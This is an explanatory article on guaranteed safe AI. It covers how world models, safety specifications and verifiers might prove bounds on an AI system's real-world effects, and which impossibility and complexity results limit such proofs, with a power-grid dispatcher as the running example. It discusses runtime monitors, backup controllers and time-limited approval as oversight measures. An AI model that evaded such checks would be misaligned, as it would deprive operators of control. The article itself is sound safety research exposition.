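# Limits of predictive world models and the predictability of advanced AI's real-world effects

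## What a guarantee about an AI system's effects requires

A world model describes what would follow from a given action. People write some world models by hand, such as the equations that predict how an aircraft responds to its rudder, and machines learn others from data. Robots and game-playing programs use them to plan. A group of AI safety researchers has recently proposed a more demanding use, in which an AI system would act only after a separate program had proved, from a mathematical model of the world, that the consequences would stay within agreed limits.

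Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can model power grids, economies or people accurately enough, and whether this can be done before superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The evidence comes from mathematics, weather forecasting, social science and the track record of deployed software.

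### Outputs and outcomes

An AI system could dispatch a regional power grid by setting, every five minutes, how much electricity each power station should produce. It would have to keep the grid's frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) within limits. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the stations supply and rises when they draw less. If it strays too far, protective equipment starts disconnecting generators and customers, and a blackout can follow.

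Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. To prove that it never orders a station to exceed its rated output, a checker needs only the program and the range of possible inputs, and no knowledge of electricity, because the claim is about the system's outputs. Proving that the grid's frequency never leaves its limits, which is a claim about outcomes, also requires a world model: an account of what the orders do to the grid. The program alone is not enough because the same orders can keep the frequency within its limits on a mild evening but not on an evening when a transmission line fails.

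*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the gap between verifying software and guaranteeing its physical effects. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the lander's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software and programming faults, so even perfect code would leave about 80 percent of that risk in place.

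Claims about outputs can still be useful. In a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. A proof that the machine makes only listed sequences is a claim about its outputs. The arrangement relies on the board to judge outcomes, including whether the listed sequences are harmless.

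### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the standard account of how to prove claims about outcomes. Their scheme joins the world model to two other parts. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, or how probable an unacceptable one may be. A verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. What comes out is a guarantee: a proved bound on the probability of violating the specification, valid if the world model's assumptions hold. (The authors also admit weaker products, such as estimates that converge on a correct bound as computing time grows.)

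In their formal version, the AI system is a policy π, which turns each history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over next actions. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of world states, A the actions and O the observations. Given a state and an action, it returns a *set* of probability distributions over what the system will observe and which state the world will move to. A model confident in its probabilities returns a single distribution; a less confident one returns many. The specification assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the frequency leaves its limits within 24 hours. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The 24 hours are the guarantee's horizon, meaning how far into the future it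 reaches. For the grid that is 288 steps.

The scheme's most demanding condition is that the world model should include "all potential future effects" of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. How much the model must include depends on the specification. A modeller can leave out most of human life for a specification about frequency, but it is hard to name anything that one could safely leave out for "nobody is harmed".

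Assessing harm is also harder for the model because it requires comparing an action's outcome with what the alternatives would have led to. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm through a causal model, a diagram of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the context fixes a default utility, roughly what people could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default where some alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose the dispatcher cuts power to a district for an hour, leaving residents below their default of uninterrupted supply. Whether the dispatcher harmed them depends on whether another order would have kept their lights on or brought down the whole grid, which can't be determined from a log of the dispatcher's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues concede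 that applying the definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Verification is also difficult, though AI is making it easier. Nora Ammann, who wrote the 2025 reply to critics, directs a programme on this approach at the British research agency ARIA. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists grid balancing as a possible use. Directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, so the programme favours certificates. AI searches for a mathematical object whose existence implies stability, and a small trusted program checks it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search, trust in the result will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People still have to audit these, and many of the assumptions are in the world model.

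### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the grid.

| Level | World model | A case from the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the system's design | A dispatcher that ran for a year without incident, trusted on the assumption that next year will be similar |
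| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that has learned from ten years of recordings to predict the next five minutes |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to human-made ones | A system that proposes thousands of accounts of how weather drives demand, and must give real weight to those in the engineering literature |
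| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same accounts, after power engineers have checked every equation and probability |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A heating model for a transmission line, with a proof that it leaves out nothing the underlying physics permits |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A filter that provably never passes on an order above a station's rated output, whatever data arrive |

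Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model. Level 0 relies on past performance. A car that has driven itself a million miles without trouble gives good evidence of a low failure rate, as long as road conditions stay the same. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then the evidence no longer applies. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is built or tested and those in which it is used. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI itself creates unprecedented situations. It cannot invalidate a Level 5 proof, which holds in every possible world. However, a claim that general rarely provides much information about outcomes in the actual world, and the example in the table is about the system's outputs.

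Level 4 is the most ambitious of the levels that have a model. Its advocates point out that current physics is accurate for everything an ordinary machine will encounter, so the obstacle is the immense amount of computation required. The paper acknowledges that even perfect physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

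Much of the recent work falls in the middle levels. Language models can write world models as human-readable program code, which reaches Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly someone audits it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which generated code must pass syntax checks, trial runs in a sandbox and tests of declared invariants (conditions that must always hold). These checks catch broken or inconsistent code, but code can pass all of them and still describe the world incorrectly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning the predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and measuring the error the simplification introduces.

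A good forecasting record alone does not move a model up the scale. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) adds that a model can learn which things occur together without learning what an intervention would do. For example, grid operators buy extra reserve power when they expect trouble. A model trained on their records could predict trouble very well from high reserves, but it would be useless or even harmful for deciding how much reserve to buy.

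### Exact predictions, probabilities and bounds

A model might give an exact prediction of the temperature of one of the grid's transformers at noon tomorrow, such as 43 degrees. It might instead give a probability, such as a 2 percent chance that the temperature will be above 50 degrees, or a bound, such as less than 50 degrees.

If the thermometer reads 44, the exact prediction was wrong and the bound was right. Ammann uses the "less than 50" case to answer people who object that no model matches reality perfectly. A bound can be true without being exact, and it does not require complete knowledge of the starting conditions. The probability is harder to judge, because a reading of 44 neither confirms nor refutes a 2 percent chance of exceeding 50. Checking that probability requires many comparable days and some reason to think they are comparable.

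A guarantee can also combine a probability with a bound, as in "at most a 1 percent chance that the temperature exceeds 50", and most guarantees in this literature have that form. Dickson accuses advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper contains no such promise, since a specification may itself set a tolerable probability of harm.

A model that yields true bounds is called a sound overapproximation. It includes every future that can happen, and possibly some that cannot. One way to build such a model is to use nondeterminism, which here means listing what might happen without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every possibility on the list.

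A true bound is useful only if it is tight enough to show that a plan meets the specification. Suppose a model guarantees that a transformer will stay below 50 degrees, and its temperature would actually peak at 44. That guarantee is enough to approve the plan if the limit is 60 degrees, but not if the limit is 45, even though the plan would have complied. A guarantee that the transformer will stay below 1,000 degrees would also be true, but almost useless. A loose model makes the verifier reject many safe plans, and a loose enough model makes it reject all of them.

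A disagreement about viruses shows that bounding effects can take less work than predicting them precisely, but that a bound can also rule out useful things. Dickson maintains that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would take a simulation of the whole human body over years, whereas in 2022 a leading team managed 20 simulated minutes of one minimal cell. Ammann answers that a guarantee of non-infection needs much less, because it would be enough to compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pairing would let the virus in. Ammann accepts that this test would also ban some helpful gene therapies. The test is beyond current capabilities, and it covers only one route to harm. It would not cover another that Dickson mentions, in which someone inserts DNA directly into human cells by gene editing.

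### What the grid's model must cover

The equipment looks easiest to model. Engineers know the physics of generators and lines, manufacturers publish ratings, and maintenance records give breakdown rates. But frequency can change within seconds, so a model with five-minute steps must also include the automatic controllers that act between one dispatch and the next.

Weather drives wind and solar output, as well as demand for heating. It is a standard case of chaos, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so predicting it looks manageable five minutes ahead and much less so over a week. We can always bound a wind farm's output between zero and its rated output. But a dispatcher with no better bound must keep enough other power stations ready to replace every wind farm in the region at once.

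A single household's electricity use is unpredictable, but variations between households average out across a million of them. Ammann restricts the approach to human behaviour that averages out in this way. Averages mislead when people act together, for instance when they all put the kettle on at half-time, or when they react to the forecast. If the operator announces that electricity will be expensive that evening and customers cut their use in response, the announcement changes the demand it was meant to predict, making it a reflexive prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and recommend using nondeterminism for human behaviour and stronger models for the engineered parts of the system.

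Attackers seem the hardest to account for, because they choose the worst moment to act and past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do. Omohundro notes that proofs about software are enough if an adversary can get in only through the designed digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device and of what the attacker can do to it. The guarantee does not cover attacks missing from the model.

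Proponents expect the model to be wrong sometimes. They write model error as ε, the largest probability per time step that the world does something the model does not allow, and the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. They also want a runtime monitor that compares events with the model during operation and raises an alarm when they disagree. A simpler backup controller then takes over, which helps only if it can still bring the grid to safety.

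The main dispute is whether such bounds can be tight enough to be useful. Proponents think they can, at least where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate. Ammann, for example, considers electrical grids a good fit and chatbots a poor one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would suggest that accurate world models are possible. Critics reply that useful bounds are unattainable for open environments. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the world model matches reality. Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called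 it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be non-vacuous (tight enough to prove anything of interest), and complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important.

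## What impossibility theorems rule out

Since the 1930s, mathematicians have proved that no procedure can answer certain questions about computers and, later, that the same is true of some idealised fluids, magnets and bouncing balls. Each theorem rests on assumptions, typically that a predictor must handle every possible system or that the system runs forever. Writers on AI safety sometimes cite these theorems as evidence against formal guarantees, but the assumptions may not hold for a proof about one power grid over 24 hours.

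### Questions about programs

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine which will happen for every program and every input, a task called the halting problem. Suppose a checking program could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if it ran on its own text. D then runs forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stops if it is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker can exist.

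Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result on the halting problem to any question about a program's input-output behaviour, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) gives the example that no general method can tell whether a program squares its input. The proof reuses Turing's result. A dispatch program could run an unrelated calculation and order a power station to exceed its rated output only if that calculation finishes. A method that could always tell whether such programs give the dangerous order could also tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

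Having an AI system do the checking does not help, because the proofs cover every algorithm. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves this for AI systems that verify programs, including those that check whether a program ever carries out some predefined "harmful" behaviour. The proof uses programs that refer to the AI system checking them, and it assumes that this system is well-behaved and never enters a harmful state itself.

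All these results assume that the checker must return the right answer for every program and that programs can use unlimited memory. A verifier in the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues does not have to be right about every program, because it may refuse any controller it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem implies that it will refuse some safe controllers, but does not make its approvals wrong. Engineers can also write controllers that are easy to verify, such as a filter that compares each order with the station's rated output and passes on the smaller number, although no method works for all filters.

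The same trade-off exists for hybrid systems, which combine digital steps with continuous physical change, as in a power grid dispatched by a computer. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes a long effort to identify the hybrid systems for which an algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable. Such an algorithm exists for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks attached, and several verification tools rely on these automata. An engineer could use a timed automaton to represent a breaker that opens after two seconds of overload. The question remains open for some systems that look very simple, such as a single number updated repeatedly by a rule made of a few straight-line pieces.

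Restricting the design helps only with the parts of a system that someone designs. An engineer can choose a simpler controller for a power grid, for example, but can't simplify the weather that affects the grid.

### Computers made of fluid

Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that physical motion can carry out a computation, so questions about the motion can be as undecidable as questions about programs. His construction starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape, which it reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. Moore represented the tape as a point in a square. The symbols to the left of the reading head give the digits of the point's horizontal coordinate, written in base 3, and the remaining symbols give the digits of its vertical coordinate. One step of the machine then corresponds to moving a finite number of blocks of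 the square.

In *Towards a Fluid Computer*, Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024) review how they constructed a fluid flow that simulates a Turing machine. They smoothed the movement of blocks that represents the machine's steps into a continuous transformation of a disc, and constructed a steady flow that carries each particle out of the disc and back to the place where the transformation would put it. A particle that starts at the point representing the machine's input eventually enters a certain region of the fluid if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide, for all such starting points, whether the particle will reach that region.

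This obstacle is different from chaos. The flow is deterministic and its starting point is known exactly, so there is no small error to grow. More recent papers extend the list of systems. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) covers fluids with viscosity, and *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) covers a ball bouncing on a flat table. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) notes important differences between the fluid results and emulating a universal computer in the strict formal sense.

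Real fluids lack several things the constructions need. The flow that Cardona and colleagues built on a three-dimensional sphere has no viscosity and requires a specially chosen geometry in part of the space. Their version in ordinary space has infinite energy, and they call it non-physical. Real fluids also lack the precision to encode an unlimited tape. If the disc were a metre wide, the 21st symbol to the left of the reading head would shift the particle by about the width of an atom, so a real liquid could not encode a longer tape.

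Fluid equations can also behave differently from real fluids. In September 2026 AI produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid motion, can break down under a suitable external force. Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* describes such breakdowns as mathematical blips that could never happen in a real fluid. Undecidability in the equations is therefore weak evidence that the behavior of a real river is undecidable.

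A finite horizon removes most of the difficulty. The particle's fate is undecidable because the question covers all future time, whereas anyone can find out whether a computer program halts within 288 steps by running it for 288 steps. The horizon should limit the number of steps as well as the time, because some mathematical models of hybrid systems switch infinitely many times in a finite period. Checking even a short horizon may take a lot of computation. Bournez and Pouly list several results on how hard reachability remains when time is bounded.

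### Processes without shortcuts

We can always run a program to see what it does, but there may be no faster way to find out. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that complex systems normally have no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. To learn the state of an irreducible system after a million steps, you have to carry out a million steps or do something equally laborious.

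Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each new cell depends on the three cells above it. There are 256 possible rules. Under Rule 30, a new cell is black if the cell above-left is black and the other two are white, or if the cell above-left is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from one black cell, the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether computing the nth cell of that column takes at least n steps. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an explanatory web page from October 2026, lists the problem as open, so irreducibility remains unproved even for the best-known example.

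The claim that some computations have no shortcut is hard to state precisely. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that any single result has a trivially fast program that just prints it, so a definition has to concern the whole sequence of results. They also show that a universal computer, one able to run any program, allows no general speed-up beyond a small factor that grows with the square of a logarithm. This is because some tasks provably need nearly all the time that their known algorithms take, and a larger general speed-up would shorten those tasks too. The result establishes that shortcuts are sometimes missing, but not whether weather or electricity demand is such a case.

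Irreducibility also leaves open the simplest way to predict a system, which is to simulate each step. As Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) note in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, a faster computer can perform the same steps sooner. A dispatcher's world model can therefore predict the grid's state at five o'clock by simulating every step until then, as long as it runs faster than the grid.

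More importantly, few people want to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to replace each of the 256 automata with a coarser one. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, reduced each block to a single symbol, and looked for a simpler rule for updating the symbols. They accepted only exact replacements, for which running the original and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening first and then running the simpler rule, whatever the starting row.

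Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. If one groups its cells in threes and marks a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from the edges until they disappear. The small details of Rule 146 still look random, but one can predict what happens to its larger black regions. They found no coarse description for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether the cause was something deep or too little computing power. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the probability of finding a coarse description approaches one as the groups of cells get larger.

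Zenil and colleagues object that nobody can know whether predictions from a coarse rule will keep working for all starting rows and all times. That seems too strong, because whether a coarse rule is exact depends on a finite list of block combinations. Once someone has checked the list, the rule is known to hold for every starting row and at all times. The objection is stronger for Rule 30, for which nobody has found a coarse rule. A coarse description may also contain little that anyone wants to know, since Israeli and Goldenfeld took whichever ones existed rather than choosing them for usefulness.

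Large-scale averages are not always easier to predict than details. Gu and colleagues proved that some are undecidable in the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet in which each site is in one of two states and interacts with its neighbours. They arranged the interactions so that, in the state of lowest energy, each layer of the magnet records one time step of a cellular automaton. They then inserted "magnifier" blocks, whose many sites all take the value of a single bit in the computation, so the magnetisation of the whole lattice depends on how the computation turns out. No algorithm can calculate that magnetisation for every lattice of this kind. The theorem requires an infinite lattice, and Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists would call any finite system with finite energy computable. They reply that physicists understand real magnets through concepts that are exact only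 in the infinite limit. That is a good reason to care about the result when explaining physical systems, but a power grid has a finite number of generators, so the theorem does not rule out a guarantee about its behaviour.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) derives a limit on prediction from the fact that a predictor is part of the universe it makes predictions about. The limit holds even in a finite world without chaos, and even for a predictor with unlimited computing power.

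The set-up is very general. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and let u be one of them. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, describes a predictor by two functions. X(u) is how someone has set it up in history u, including the question it has to answer. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the quantity to predict. The device "infers" Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setting x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

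Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

If Γ(u) = −Y(u), the opposite of the device's own answer, then for γ = 1 the device would need a setting under which Y(u) = 1 exactly when −Y(u) = 1, that is, when Y(u) = −1. This is impossible, so every such device fails to infer at least one function.

For example, an engineer could wire a lamp to do the opposite of what a computer's screen predicts. If the screen shows a prediction at eleven o'clock of whether the lamp will be on at noon, that prediction will be wrong, even if the computer has data on the position of every atom in the building.

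However, the impossible question is very specific. A second computer that only watches the screen can predict the lamp perfectly, and so can the first if it keeps its answer off the screen. A nondeterministic model that lists both "on" and "off" is also correct, and if both outcomes are acceptable, the verifier can approve the plan. The theorem matters most where people or machines respond to a published forecast, as with reflexive predictions. Wolpert also proves that no universe can contain two "strong" inference devices, the counterparts of universal computers in this theory. These results do not imply that a predictor must fail at questions unrelated to its own answers.

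Computability sets a further limit on learning a world model from data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal way to predict a sequence: consider every program that could have produced the data so far, give shorter programs more weight, and average their predictions. Zenil and colleagues write that, with nothing else to go on, no method predicts better than the closely related distribution that Leonid Levin defined. Real predictors have to approximate, because computing this distribution would require knowing which programs eventually produce the data and which run forever without doing so, and nobody can compute that.

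Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a computable predictor must be complex to learn a wide range of sequences. For any computable predictor p, there is a sequence that p always gets wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running p and writing down the opposite of each prediction, so the program is only slightly longer than p. Therefore, if p can learn to predict every sequence that a program of length n can generate, p must be about n long or longer. Legg also showed that such predictors exist for every n, but that for any given system of axioms, once n is large enough, it is impossible to prove that a particular predictor is one of them.

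Beyond some level of complexity, no one can prove that a world model can learn every environment. But a grid model only needs to be right about one grid, and engineers can write much of it from known physics instead of leaving a general-purpose learner to discover it.

*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a related problem of size. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete copy of it, least of all one that includes the agent and the copy itself. Standard theories of ideal learning assume that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses, and this assumption often fails for an embedded agent. A sound overapproximation is less demanding, because it can include the real outcome among those it allows while omitting almost every detail of the world.

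### Finite systems that are too large to check

Many questions that are undecidable in general become decidable for finite systems, but answering them can take an impractical amount of computation. A program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ memory states. If it runs for longer than that without stopping, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so the halting problem is decidable for such programs. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, a problem that engineers who verify hardware and software call state explosion. A system of 300 two-state parts has 2³⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a regional power grid has far more than 300 switches.

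A verifier does not always have to check every state individually. For example, it can bound the total output of 300 generators by adding up their minimum outputs and then their maximum outputs. That bound holds whatever the generators do, but it includes combinations that never occur, and it becomes loose when parts depend on each other, as when one failed line pushes its current onto the next.

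Many checks on interacting parts reduce to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition mentions three switches, for instance "switch 4 is open, or switch 9 is open, or switch 17 is closed". If the list combines the grid's rules with the condition that a limit is broken, any solution is a way to break the limit, and the absence of a solution is a safety proof. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. In late November 2026, Maier described the question as still unsettled in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026).

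For years researchers also relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. AI refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, with a proof written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which verification requires when the specification is a probability. OpenAI announced a refutation the day before.

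OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) overturns a theoretical argument about computing time but has so far changed nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm tries every combination until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can hold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised it to 96 percent when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November.

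Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case. Chip designers routinely use satisfiability solvers on problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, which works because real circuits have a structure that the solvers exploit. Researchers would have to test solvers on models of a power grid or a city to find out how much exploitable structure those models have.

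Robin Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) considers an AI system that checks its behaviour against rules containing ambiguous words. Even if each word has only two possible meanings, deciding whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the rules together is NP-complete. Young infers that a system which responds quickly to complex rules cannot be verifying them completely. That does not follow for every set of rules, since many individual cases of an NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. Young limits the barrier to the worst case and leaves open which approximations would preserve safety.

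*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) combines this result with an argument from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as "harm" is incomplete. The incompleteness is in the specification, not the world model, and it affects a requirement like "nobody is harmed" but not "the frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz". Young proposes relying on physical limits that hold whatever the software does. On a grid, one such limit would be a fuse that melts above a certain current. Proving that the fuse will melt still requires a world model, but that model only has to cover a piece of wire.

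### "Not everything" and "not this"

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply such theorems to AI forecasting. It combines the limit that chaos places on long forecasts with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Ganguly concludes that an AI agent cannot in general compute its own prediction horizon, the longest time over which its forecasts stay within a chosen tolerance. The agent would have to check its predictor over every length of time and from every starting state, a task Ganguly relates to the halting problem.

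The argument is only a sketch. Ganguly does not construct the step that would turn a halting question into a question about forecasts, and claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos taken separately. Even if that step can be supplied, the proposition would still concern arbitrary environments and the exact maximum time for which forecasts hold. A grid operator works in one environment, and a proof that the forecasts hold for at least 24 hours would be enough, even if nobody could ever work out whether they fail after 30 hours or 40.

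A specific safety property can be easy to prove even when a system's long-run behaviour is undecidable in general. Rule 110, one of Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata, is a universal computer, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Suppose a safety specification forbids the pattern white-black-white-black-white in any row after the first. Five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and none of the 128 possible combinations of those seven produces the pattern. It therefore never appears after the first row, whatever the starting row and however long the automaton runs. Israeli and Goldenfeld used this fact to build a coarse version of Rule 110, whose behaviour they called trivial. It is trivial as a prediction, but a safety guarantee is exactly this kind of claim, that something never happens.

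Other patterns in Rule 110 have no proof as short as this example's. Some true bounds on infinite systems have no proof at all. Gu and colleagues show that for each of their undecidable averages, there is some lattice whose value nobody can prove. But every true bound on a finite model over a finite number of steps can be proved by listing all the possible futures. Anyone who claims that no one can prove a 24-hour bound on a grid's frequency therefore has to show, for that grid, that the frequency can leave its limits, that every proof is too long to find or check, or that no available model is both true of it and tight enough to use.

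## Guarantees that can be proved from imperfect models

A safety proof can allow for some error in its world model if someone can bound how often the model is wrong. The calculation is short, but finding that bound and keeping the model precise enough for the proof to work are much harder.

### How model error adds up

Suppose a verifier has proved that a dispatch policy keeps the grid's frequency within its limits for n steps, in every future the model allows. If the model error is ε, the world stays within the model for the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, the same holds for the second step, so it stays within the model for both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Continuing in this way gives

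P(specification holds for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Dalrymple and colleagues give this bound in a footnote. It does not assume that errors are independent, but ε has to hold at every step, whatever came before, including during a storm. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a violation even though many would do no harm.

The grid's 288 steps a day add up to 105,120 in a year.

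| Model error per step (ε) | Average time between errors | Bound for one day | Bound for one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 weeks | 97% | 0.003% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 years | 99.97% | 90% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 95 years | 99.997% | 99% |

At 0.003 percent, the proof no longer gives the operator any useful information about the year as a whole, but this does not mean that a blackout within the year is almost certain.

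Changing the step length makes little difference, because the guarantee depends on the number of errors per year. With one-minute steps, there would be five times as many steps, so ε would have to be five times smaller to give the same guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With ε at 10⁻⁴, each day's approval would carry a 97 percent guarantee, but over 365 consecutive days the bound falls back to 0.003 percent. Daily approval lowers the risk over a year only if the operators use the new data to correct the model, or if a monitor detects an error early enough for a backup controller to take over.

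### Measuring how often the model is wrong

An operator can estimate ε by running the model alongside the real grid and counting its errors. If the steps are independent and each has error probability ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/ε, so after n steps without an error, the error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence (the rule of three). Showing that ε is at most 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million steps without an error, or 28 years of grid operation. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million steps, or 45 years.

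Real steps are not independent. A heat wave affects thousands in a row, so 28 years of operation contain far fewer than three million separate tests. An operator could avoid the wait by replaying 28 years of archived data and checking that the model allows everything that happened, but the early recordings would come from a grid with hardly any solar power, and all of them would come from a grid run by human dispatchers. The guarantee depends on the error rate under the AI system's own policy, which may lead the grid into conditions no human dispatcher ever created, especially if the system's planner favours actions whose risks the model underestimates.

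Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software. Regulators wanted critical systems in civil aircraft to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. That sounds extreme, but it still leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft suffers such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from t₀ hours of testing without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

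t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So the observer should expect a 50 percent chance that the software will run without failure for as long as it already has. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years. For the grid, one year without a model error gives a 50 percent chance of a second error-free year, and raising that chance to 99 percent would take 99 error-free years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates, even for software designed to tolerate faults.

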